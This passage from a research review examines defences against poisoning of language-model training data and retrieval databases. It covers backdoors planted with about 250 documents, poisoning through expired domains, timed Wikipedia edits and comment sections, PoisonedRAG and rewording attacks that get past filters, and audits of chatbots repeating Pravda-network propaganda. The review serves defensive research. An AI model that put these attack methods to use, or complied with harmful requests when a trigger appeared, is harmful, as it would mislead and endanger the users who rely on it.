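The detailed quality score reduced the data needed by about 40%, as much as the address did, and the free description of topic and format reduced it by 20%. Using the address and the detailed quality score together was no better in the end than using either one alone. All the differences are small, at most one percentage point.

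None of the experiments so far in this section tested deliberate poisoning. They show that source labels can help a model learn faster from ordinary web text, which has many errors but no attacker who adapts to the labels.

### Credibility or grouping

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with its own random string, so that every Wikipedia article might start with "7dsjuj3a". The model did just as well, averaging 56.7%. The labels therefore only needed to show which documents came from the same domain, without identifying it.

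A model can learn credibility from labels that mean nothing to it beforehand. The tags in the implicit meta-learning experiments were also random strings, and the model still learned which one was reliable. Scrambling a site's name removes whatever the model already knew about the site, but the site's documents still share a label, which is enough for the model to learn the site's track record. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for MeCo's gain, and the result with scrambled names is consistent with both. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may just organise what it learns better when related documents have the same label, without learning which groups are good.

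Other results favour the second explanation. MeCo worked almost as well (56.6%) with short topic descriptions in place of domain names. A topic doesn't show who wrote a text, and a poisoned page about vaccines would have the same topic label as an honest one. The last row of the table gives stronger evidence. Five tokens that were the same for every document couldn't carry any information about the source, yet they produced 40% of the gain from full web addresses. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, so the model was apparently detecting quality from the text itself.

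They also found contrary evidence. A classifier could predict a document's quality more accurately from the internal values of a model trained with web addresses than from those of an ordinary model. But the quality score measures how educational a text is, and a well-written falsehood can score highly.

A direct test would repeat the second stage of the tag experiment during real pretraining. The researchers would invent some facts, plant half under a reliable website's label and half under an unreliable one's, and ask the trained model about them without a label. If it had learned both halves equally well, the labels would only be grouping documents. To test security as well, some of the planted facts should come from an attacker who had first published accurate pages under the same label.

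Even then, many sites would have too short a record. In the dataset used for MeCo, only the largest 2% of domains had more than about 100 documents each, and these supplied 65% of the text. An attacker can easily use one of the smaller domains, and the model would have little evidence about it before the poison arrived.

The final 10% of MeCo's training leaves a further gap in the defence, because these documents have no source label and the model can't discount them by source. A developer who relies on labels for security should use only well-checked text in that phase.

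### About 250 documents are enough for a backdoor

The protection a low weight gives depends on how much poison an attack needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a share, such as 0.1%, which would make attacks harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

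The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

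Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. With Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack's success.

These backdoors are simple, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. A builder could therefore use the least trusted sources early and finish with the most trusted ones. How fast the backdoor faded depended on how the poison was mixed in, and the researchers compared only three mixtures.

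The result undermines a basic assumption of weighted averaging, that honest data dilutes the effect of poison. In the spam filter from the first section, adding honest users shrinks the spammers' share and therefore their effect. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, more honest text gives no such protection. Dilution does help against poison meant to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens grew. The damage was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage by 90% if $a$ were 1 and by 68% if it were 0.5.

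### What a lower weight would do

Suppose that a document with weight $w$ counts as $w$ documents. This is an assumption, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. A backdoor would then need about $250/w$ poisoned documents:

| Weight of the attacker's source | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

If a source's pages get a weight of 0.1, an attacker needs ten times as many of them, or 2,500 instead of 250. A publisher with a text generator can put that many online cheaply, so trust weights above zero would stop only attackers who can't easily produce more text.

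Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the builder applies the weight. If the training program keeps each document from a source with probability 0.1 and drops the rest, about 250 of 2,500 published documents reach the training data, so an attacker has to publish ten times as many. If the program keeps every document and multiplies its training error by 0.1, the number needed is less certain. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text. In that case, many small steps might work better than the assumption implies, and fewer than 2,500 documents would be enough. But clean text between the poisoned documents might also cancel the small steps, which would raise the number. Dropping documents at random is therefore more predictable.

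A ceiling on each source's total weight gives better protection than a low weight per document, because an attacker can't get around it by publishing more pages. If no unverified domain can count for more than five documents, an attacker who needs 250 documents must use 50 domains. But the ceiling can't apply to every site. In the dataset used for MeCo, the largest 0.2% of domains had more than about 1,000 documents each and supplied 42% of the text, and a limit of five would discard nearly all of that text. A builder would have to check these large sites individually and exempt the good ones. An attacker's best option would then be to get text onto an exempt site.

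### Poison under a trusted label

One way to pass off poisoned text as coming from a reliable source is to buy the source's domain. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pages. If a domain on the list has expired, an attacker can register it and put new content at the old addresses. People who then download the dataset get poisoned pages under a source label that is trusted because of what the previous owner published.

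Attackers can also poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but many people train models on complete copies of the encyclopedia made at intervals. Someone who can predict when the next copy will reach an article can insert a falsehood just before, and the copy will keep it even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and others estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of the Dolma training dataset. That is far more than an attacker would need to create the kind of backdoor Souly and colleagues tested.

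Such a capture is more valuable to an attacker when the source is highly trusted. Builders often want to give an encyclopedia extra weight, for instance by training on it several times. On the same assumption as before, 50 poisoned articles with a weight of 5 would have the same effect as 250 poisoned documents of ordinary weight.

Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. The publisher of a list can add a checksum for each page, a short code computed from the content, so that users can reject any page that has changed, although this also rejects pages with harmless changes. An archive that stores the pages themselves avoids the problem for text it has already collected, but it may collect the new owner's pages on its next visit. A trust score should therefore apply to a domain for a particular period and start again when the domain changes hands. For Wikipedia, the builder can use only versions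 of articles that have stood unchanged for several days, or the articles can be copied in an unpredictable order.

Neither remedy works when a trusted site publishes text from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections. They simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by replacing real comments with poisoned ones, and followed the text through the filters used for a recent training dataset:

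- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- In 71.9% of those, the comment survived when the software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of the pages that were left passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. If the attacker tried only pages with comment sections and could post on all of them, it would take about 6,300 attempts. The filters helped little, because pages with ordinary comments passed them only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with poisoned comments.

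Those numbers don't prove that comments can plant a backdoor, because 250 comments may not be equivalent to 250 of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues tested a different kind of harm, a bias towards one of two competing companies. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained 0.001% to 0.1% poison, and the models shifted clearly towards the company the attacker chose. After training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

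A trust score for the whole domain can't deal with poison in a comment, because the comment has the same label as the article above it. The builder needs to separate the two when extracting the text, and either drop the comments or give them their own label and a low weight. Rewriting the training text with another language model is less effective. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish, but left the meaning of about two-thirds of the false or biased claims intact.

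As of 2026, published tests of source weighting against poisoned pretraining data are hard to find. The closest results come from systems that look up documents instead of learning from them. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), for example, ranking an AI agent's poisoned memories by provenance partly restored its accuracy.

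## Weighing sources when a model answers from retrieved documents

Many systems give a language model documents to read before it answers a question. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has two steps:

1. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers called an embedding, compares it with the stored embedding of every text in a database, and picks the most similar texts, often five or ten.
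2. The model receives those texts together with the question and writes an answer.

When a model answers from retrieved documents, trust scores affect its answer, or a memory that an AI agent stores for later, but not the model's parameters. This makes mistakes easier to undo, because a developer who finds a poisoned document can delete it before the next question.

### How five documents can take over an answer

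The retriever measures how similar a text is to the question, not whether the text is true. The PoisonedRAG attack exploits this by planting texts with two parts. The first makes the retriever pick the text, in the simplest version by repeating the question, and the second states the false answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of texts that make a system answer "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI.

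They planted five such texts per question in a database of 2.7 million texts and had the system retrieve five texts at a time. The simplest version of the attack succeeded on 96% of the questions. The planted texts for one question made up only 0.0002% of the database, but they could make up all five texts the system retrieved. As with the 250-document backdoors in pretraining, adding clean text doesn't dilute the poison. It helps only if some of it resembles the question more closely than the planted texts do.

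### Which sources models favour without help

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models already discount poor sources, in which case a developer would have little to add. The study covered 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and used 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers also invented the sources, so the models couldn't draw on anything they had learned about real ones. A table might come from a town's civil registry, a local "Herald", a person with a common name, or a social-media user such as @GrantedMortal7505.

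For each pair, the researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the sources. The ranking was largely the same across models, with government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none, and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

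That order is sensible on average, but it depends on a source's name and claimed popularity, and an attacker can name a website after a newspaper or buy followers. Asking a model which of two sources is more credible doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the reverse of the one it showed when choosing between conflicting tables.

The order also broke down when a less credible source repeated itself. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social-media version of the same fact, presented in three ways:

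| Social-media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 points |

When two tables gave the social-media version, every model favoured it, even if both tables came from the same user, but the models kept to the government's version when a single table was credited to two users. Repeating the text therefore influenced them far more than adding a second source, though independent reports ought to count for more than repetition. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to make them favour the government's version again.

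Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. They combined this with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility. When a table without a source appeared twice against one government table, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government's table. The training had used only newspapers and named people as sources, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source that the training had not included.

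However, the repeated tables were identical, so a program that deletes duplicates would have solved the problem without any training. An attacker would reword each copy, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the fine-tuning would still work on realistic documents.

### Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

A source's name is weak evidence compared with its track record. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models use track records when they have them. In its 500 scenarios, sources disagree about a fact, such as who has custody of an object. In one test, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, which answer it would choose. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured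 how often the model's choice changed accordingly.

A source that is right half the time should get no weight on a question with two possible answers. If nothing else favours either answer, a model should therefore always choose the answer from the source with the better record, an effect of 100 percentage points. Eight of the 13 models identified the better source at least 98.8% of the time, but the effect of the sources' records on their choices ranged from 0 to 100 points. The table shows results for six of them on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the choice changed when reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one.

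| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-6 Sol relied completely on the sources' track records and almost ignored whether the sources were independent, while GPT-5.4 did nearly the opposite. A defence against collusion needs to use both. Suppose the retriever finds one page from a site that is right 90% of the time, and three pages with a different answer from sites that are right 70% of the time. The three sites all copied the same press release. A model that uses only track records gives the first page a weight of 2.20 and the copies 0.85 each, so the copies win with a total of 2.54.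 A model that uses only independence correctly counts the three copies as one report, but then has one report on each side and no reason to choose the better one. If an attacker adds a single page that supports the copies' answer but isn't itself a copy, this second model favours that answer by two to one.

GPT-6 Sol sometimes takes independence into account, despite its figure of 0.7. In a separate test with two messages, its choices changed by 42.3 points depending on whether the messages traced back to one observation or two. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.4 was 75.0. Because a model's sensitivity to copying can vary between tests, builders need to measure it on evidence laid out as it will be in the real system.

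The prompt's wording also matters, as the researchers found when they tried several ways of presenting the evidence to three Qwen models. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of exchanging the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points when they restated the relevant facts just before the decision. It reached 64.4 points when they laid out the facts source by source and gave a rule for weighing them. A second model with 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but in one with 9 billion the effect stayed at or below 0.6 points with every prompt.

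Putting a trust score in the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to apply it. It is safer to compute the weights outside the model and use them to decide which documents the model reads or how the system combines its answers.

### Scoring sources by cross-checking

RA-RAG, which Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, introduced, does this by treating each source as a separate witness. It first estimates reliability from a set of test questions:

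1. For each question, the system retrieves documents from one source at a time, and the model answers from that source's documents alone. If the documents don't support the answer, a filter replaces it with "I don't know".
2. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and scores the sources in a loop like Dawid and Skene's. In each round, a source's reliability $r_i$ is the share of its answers that agreed with the winning answer, leaving out "I don't know", and its weight in the next vote is $v_i=Nr_i-1$, where $N$ is the number of sources.

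With nine sources, a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, one that is right 60% of the time gets 4.4, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1. Two 60% sources together therefore outvote one 90% source. This is reasonable if the question has many possible wrong answers and the two sources err independently, but not if one copied the other.

To answer a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, this took about 9 model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

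Retrieving from each source separately also stops one site from crowding out the others. If an attacker plants five texts on one site, those texts can displace only other texts from that site, and the site still has one vote.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with nine simulated sources. Good sources supplied true documents 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and the number of bad sources ranged from one to seven. A plain majority vote performed much worse once more than four sources were bad, while RA-RAG continued to perform well. But the simulation decided at random which of a source's documents were false, so the false documents were not coordinated across sources. If five of the nine sources had always supplied the same false claim, they would have won the first vote and received the highest weights, for the reasons given in the section on how much a report should count.

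In a test on real claims, Hwang and colleagues estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, by checking their statements against Google News articles. The system estimated reliabilities of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from human fact-checking. This is encouraging for claims that many news outlets cover, but the researchers say that specialised topics are harder because there is less to check against. They also update the scores only periodically, so a hacked account would keep its high score until the next update.

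### Ranking documents by the kind of source

A builder without enough overlapping sources to cross-check can assign trust scores by hand. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) gave each kind of source a fixed score, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Their system retrieves fifteen candidate documents, multiplies each one's similarity to the question by its source's score, and keeps the five that rank highest.

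One test of trust weighting used 120 health documents, ten of which contained false medical claims written to match the test questions. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of false documents only fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places across ten questions. For two of the questions, the share of false documents doubled from 20% to 40%.

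The result is surprisingly weak, given that the false documents had accurate labels and scores of only 0.3 or 0.4. This may be partly because there were few good documents on the same subject. A user's post with a similarity of 0.8 and a score of 0.4 gets 0.32, which ranks it above a peer-reviewed article that has a similarity of 0.3 and gets 0.285. The system also has to fill all five places, even if the remaining candidates are poor. A builder can avoid this by setting a minimum score and giving the model fewer documents, or none.

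An attacker who can choose the label does much better, because a false page labelled as peer-reviewed scores more than three times as high as the same page labelled as AI-generated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also found that documents with false labels were harder to suppress. The system therefore has to identify the kind of source itself, for instance from a checked list of journa​ls' domains, rather than rely on the document's own label.

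### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, can be used in systems that have no source labels. It has the model answer from each retrieved document separately, so one document can't influence how the model reads another. It then collects the keywords from those answers and builds the final answer from the ones that appear often enough. The method comes with a proof that poisoned documents can't control the answer if few enough of them are retrieved.

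Like the median in federated learning, the method relies on an honest majority. According to Zhang, Xin and colleagues, it fails once an attacker has poisoned more than half of the retrieved texts. In the test described at the start of this section, the attacker could supply all five. A system that knows the sources can make a majority harder to get by grouping the documents by source and giving each group one vote, as RA-RAG does. The attacker then needs many sources instead of many pages, and needs even more if new sources start with a low score.

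RobustRAG also requires many calls to the model. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) counted 31 to 36 per question for a simplified version, whose accuracy depended heavily on how many answers a keyword had to appear in.

### Checking the text instead of the source

TRIS, published in September 2026, judges documents by their content. It retrieves 50 documents and applies up to three checks:

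1. It computes new embeddings with a second model, sorts the documents into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. It drops any document whose opening words nearly repeat the question.
3. It asks a language model for its own answer without any documents, then drops documents that contradict that answer. This check is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested the first two checks against PoisonedRAG on three sets of questions. They planted five texts per question and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, to write the answers. One of the sets, HotpotQA, is harder than the other two because its questions require facts from more than one document.

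| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Correct answers, no attack or defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |

Most of this protection came from the second check, which alone cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, but it is also the easiest to evade. An attacker who knows about TRIS can reword the question in the planted text instead of repeating it. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five reworded texts still reached the top 50. The attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 32% with the first two checks, so TRIS lost most of its effect. Running the third check on every document reduced attack success to 15% and raised accuracy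 from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

The third check is also limited, because it can spot a contradiction only if the model learned the answer in training. It produced no judgment on any of ten questions about events after the model's training, and people often use retrieval for such questions. Bin Munir and colleagues tested only attackers who knew the general design, and left attackers who know the second embedding model or the exact thresholds to future work.

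Nobody has compared TRIS with RA-RAG on the same attack, so their results can't show which is stronger. A language model can reword a text in a few seconds, and rewording got past most of TRIS. But rewording doesn't change who published the text, so a source's low score still applies. A content check, however, can catch the first bad document from a source with an excellent record, which a source score can't. It also works on text without a reliable source label, such as comments below an article. A builder who has source labels should use both, but passing a content check is weak evidence that a text is true.

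### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

Some poisoned documents will get through. When a user notices a wrong answer, the builder can use that answer to find the documents responsible. Zhang, Xin and colleagues built RAGOrigin to do this. It starts from the question and the wrong answer.

The system ranks the database by similarity to the question and takes the texts in groups of five. The model answers the question from one group at a time, and the search stops once it has failed to reproduce the wrong answer from half of the groups tried so far. If it reproduces the wrong answer from the first two groups but not from the next two, the system examines those twenty texts. It looks beyond the five texts that the model originally read because other planted texts may rank just below them and would move up if someone deleted the first five.

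RAGOrigin then measures three things about each text: how similar its embedding is to the question's, how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and how likely the wrong answer is given the text. It puts the three measures on the same scale, averages them and divides the texts into two clusters, treating the one with the higher scores as the suspected poison.

The researchers tried nine attacks on five databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time. After the texts flagged by RAGOrigin were removed, they succeeded at most 1% of the time, and RAGOrigin wrongly flagged no more than 3% of the clean texts it examined. The researchers also designed three adaptive attacks, which added a clean text, a planted text about another question or an optimised string to each planted text. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still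 found nearly all the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean ones. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

RAGOrigin removes texts but doesn't lower the trust score of whoever supplied them, though that step is simple to add. A source with 20 good contributions and no bad ones has a Beta reputation score of 0.95. If the builder traces five planted texts to it, the score falls to 0.78, or to 0.57 if each bad contribution counts as three. The source's other documents then lose influence too, including poisoned ones that nobody has reported yet.

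But this lets attackers use false reports to damage honest sources. Zhang, Xin and colleagues assume that users report wrong answers honestly. If an attacker reported a correct answer as wrong, the system would trace it to the honest documents that produced it and penalise their publishers. A person, or a check against reference data, therefore has to confirm that the answer was wrong before any source loses trust.

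Large sources also need protection from false alarms. If the system examines 1,000 innocent texts from an encyclopedia over many incidents and flags 3% of them, the encyclopedia collects 30 penalties, while a small malicious site might collect only five. The builder should therefore compare sources by the share of their examined texts that the system flags, which would be 3% for the encyclopedia and close to 100% for the malicious site.

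### Trust in an agent's own memory

AI agents often keep notes between tasks and retrieve them later, so a planted note can mislead an agent just as a planted page can. One of the nine attacks Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested, AgentPoison, was designed for agents. It succeeded 89% to 93% of the time without a defence and never succeeded after RAGOrigin removed the texts it flagged. However, they ran it on databases for answering questions, not on notes that an agent had written. The provenance ranking in *Utility Under Attack*, mentioned in the previous section, is closer to the case of agents' notes.

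An agent's memory has a problem that a document database doesn't, because the agent writes much of the memory itself. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned page from a site with a trust score of 0.2 and saves a summary. If the system records the agent as the source, the false claim gets the agent's trust score, perhaps 1. The readers in Hovland and Weiss's experiment made a similar mistake when they remembered what an article said but no longer connected it with its source.

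Each note should therefore carry its sources' labels. If a claim depends on several sources all being right, the system can give it the lowest of their scores. The system should look up the scores each time it retrieves the note instead of saving them. For example, a site's score might be 0.9 in March, when the agent writes the note, and fall to 0.2 in June, after someone discovers that the site has been spreading falsehoods, but a saved score would still be 0.9.

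Labels also prevent an agent from counting one source twice. An agent may retrieve a note, use it in a new task and save a second note with the same claim. Later it finds two notes that agree. Both come from one page and should count as one report, but a model with the repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues found would probably give them more weight. If both notes carry the page's label, the system can merge them before the model reads them. It can also find and delete every note that depends on the page if the page turns out to be false.

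## A coordinated campaign on the open web: the Pravda network

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments, but the Pravda network is a real campaign. Its websites automatically copy pro-Kremlin material and republish it in dozens of languages. Researchers have studied the network closely enough to show what source scores could and couldn't do against it.

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. According to its report *Portal Kombat* (2024), investigators started from pravda-fr.com, a site aimed at France, and followed shared server addresses, page designs and icons to 192 related sites. The five sites aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in less than three months. They copied all of them from Russian news agencies, official websites and Telegram channels, often using automatic translation.

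A year later, American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 distinct sites at 182 web addresses and estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year. Many later reports repeat this number, but it is a rough estimate based on a count of articles on ten sites over 48 hours, and one site produced more than half of the total. The site aimed at the United States wasn't in the sample, and it published more in 48 hours than all ten together. Output also changes over time. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which found over 800,000 articles on the German site in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

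Few people read these sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports about 1,000 visitors a month for the network's site on NATO, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The sites have no search function and are awkward to scroll. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspects that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for search engines and language models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". It also considers other motives, such as making people believe a claim by showing it in several places.

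### How often chatbots repeated the claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no verdict. Answers that repeated the claim but advised caution still counted as repeating it.

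Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network, and some of those debunked the false claims. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them did not link to the network. Some of the 95 came from two chatbots that never cite sources, but chatbots could also have found the claims in the sources the network copied.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, eight times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The network appeared as a source in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used it to support the false claim.

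| Type of question | Answers | Answers that cited the network |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Details found only on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is data voids, which are subjects that good sources have hardly covered. They find little evidence of successful grooming.

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap between the studies. NewsGuard asked why Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots said he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that none of the answers cited the Pravda network. Timing may also have mattered. NewsGuard had published its corrections almost seven weeks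 before the second test, so a chatbot searching the web in April could find a debunk that hadn't existed when NewsGuard ran its own test.

The 416 answers also contain less information than their number suggests, because they come from 52 combinations of question and chatbot, and three of the chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the links to the network came from Copilot. Counting links is therefore a poor way to measure how often a chatbot repeats false claims.

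The two sides disagree less than it seems. NewsGuard's co-chief executive also blames data voids (Crovitz, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*). VIGINUM had seen the same pattern in 2023, when pravda-fr.com didn't rank highly for general searches such as "Russia War" but came top of Google's results for "leader palestine syndicate". Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network isn't targeting such voids, because it copies everything. But copying everything will still fill many of them, so the defender has the same problem whether or not the network targets them.

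### Live search or training data

Both studies tested chatbots that could search the web, so neither shows that the network has changed a model's parameters. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its report on 6 March, too soon for the article to have reached the chatbot through training, which suggests that the chatbot found it by searching.

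*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, looked directly at training data. It searched the Common Crawl web archive, which many developers use for training, and found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The 40,000 articles are a tiny share of the about 2 billion pages Common Crawl collects at a time, but far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments described earlier. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because those 250 documents all trained the model to give one response to one trigger.

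DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening sentences of articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced an RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A model therefore doesn't necessarily memorise a text that is in the archive, perhaps because developers filter the archive before training.

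The test couldn't show whether models have memorised the Pravda network's own articles, because Llama's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of them. Even if a model can complete the RT article from memory, it may still answer that the claim is false when a user asks about it.

Asking a model the same questions with and without search would help to separate the two routes. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian benchmark that tests models without search, in English, Estonian and Russian. To measure the network's own effect on training, researchers would also need a second model trained on the same data without the network's pages.

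### Audits from the second half of 2026

Two later audits suggest that the problem continues. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos of how five models handled claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

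For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%.

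The results of the four audits differ partly because they count different things:

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, some with leading or malicious wording | Repeated the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, some on well-covered subjects | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
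| GDI | Subjects without mainstream coverage | Presented the claim as true | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

None of these numbers estimates how often ordinary users receive false answers, because the researchers chose subjects on which they expected trouble.

### Blocking the network's sites

The simplest form of source scoring is a list of known sites that each get a score of 0. The network's operators have changed their web addresses each time researchers exposed them. The French site, for example, moved from pravda-fr.com to fr.news-pravda.com and then to france.news-pravda.com. A list of full addresses would have missed each move, but a rule that blocks everything under news-pravda.com would cover 137 of the 182 addresses that the American Sunlight Project counted.

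New domains would escape such a rule, so the system should also look for the signs that led VIGINUM from one site to 193, and give the sites it connects the weight of a single source together. The operators could hide the connection with separate servers and designs, but the copied text would still match. VIGINUM also found that pravda-fr.com named its source at the bottom of each article, so a system can give an article the score of the Telegram channel it came from, which in one case had only 474 subscribers.

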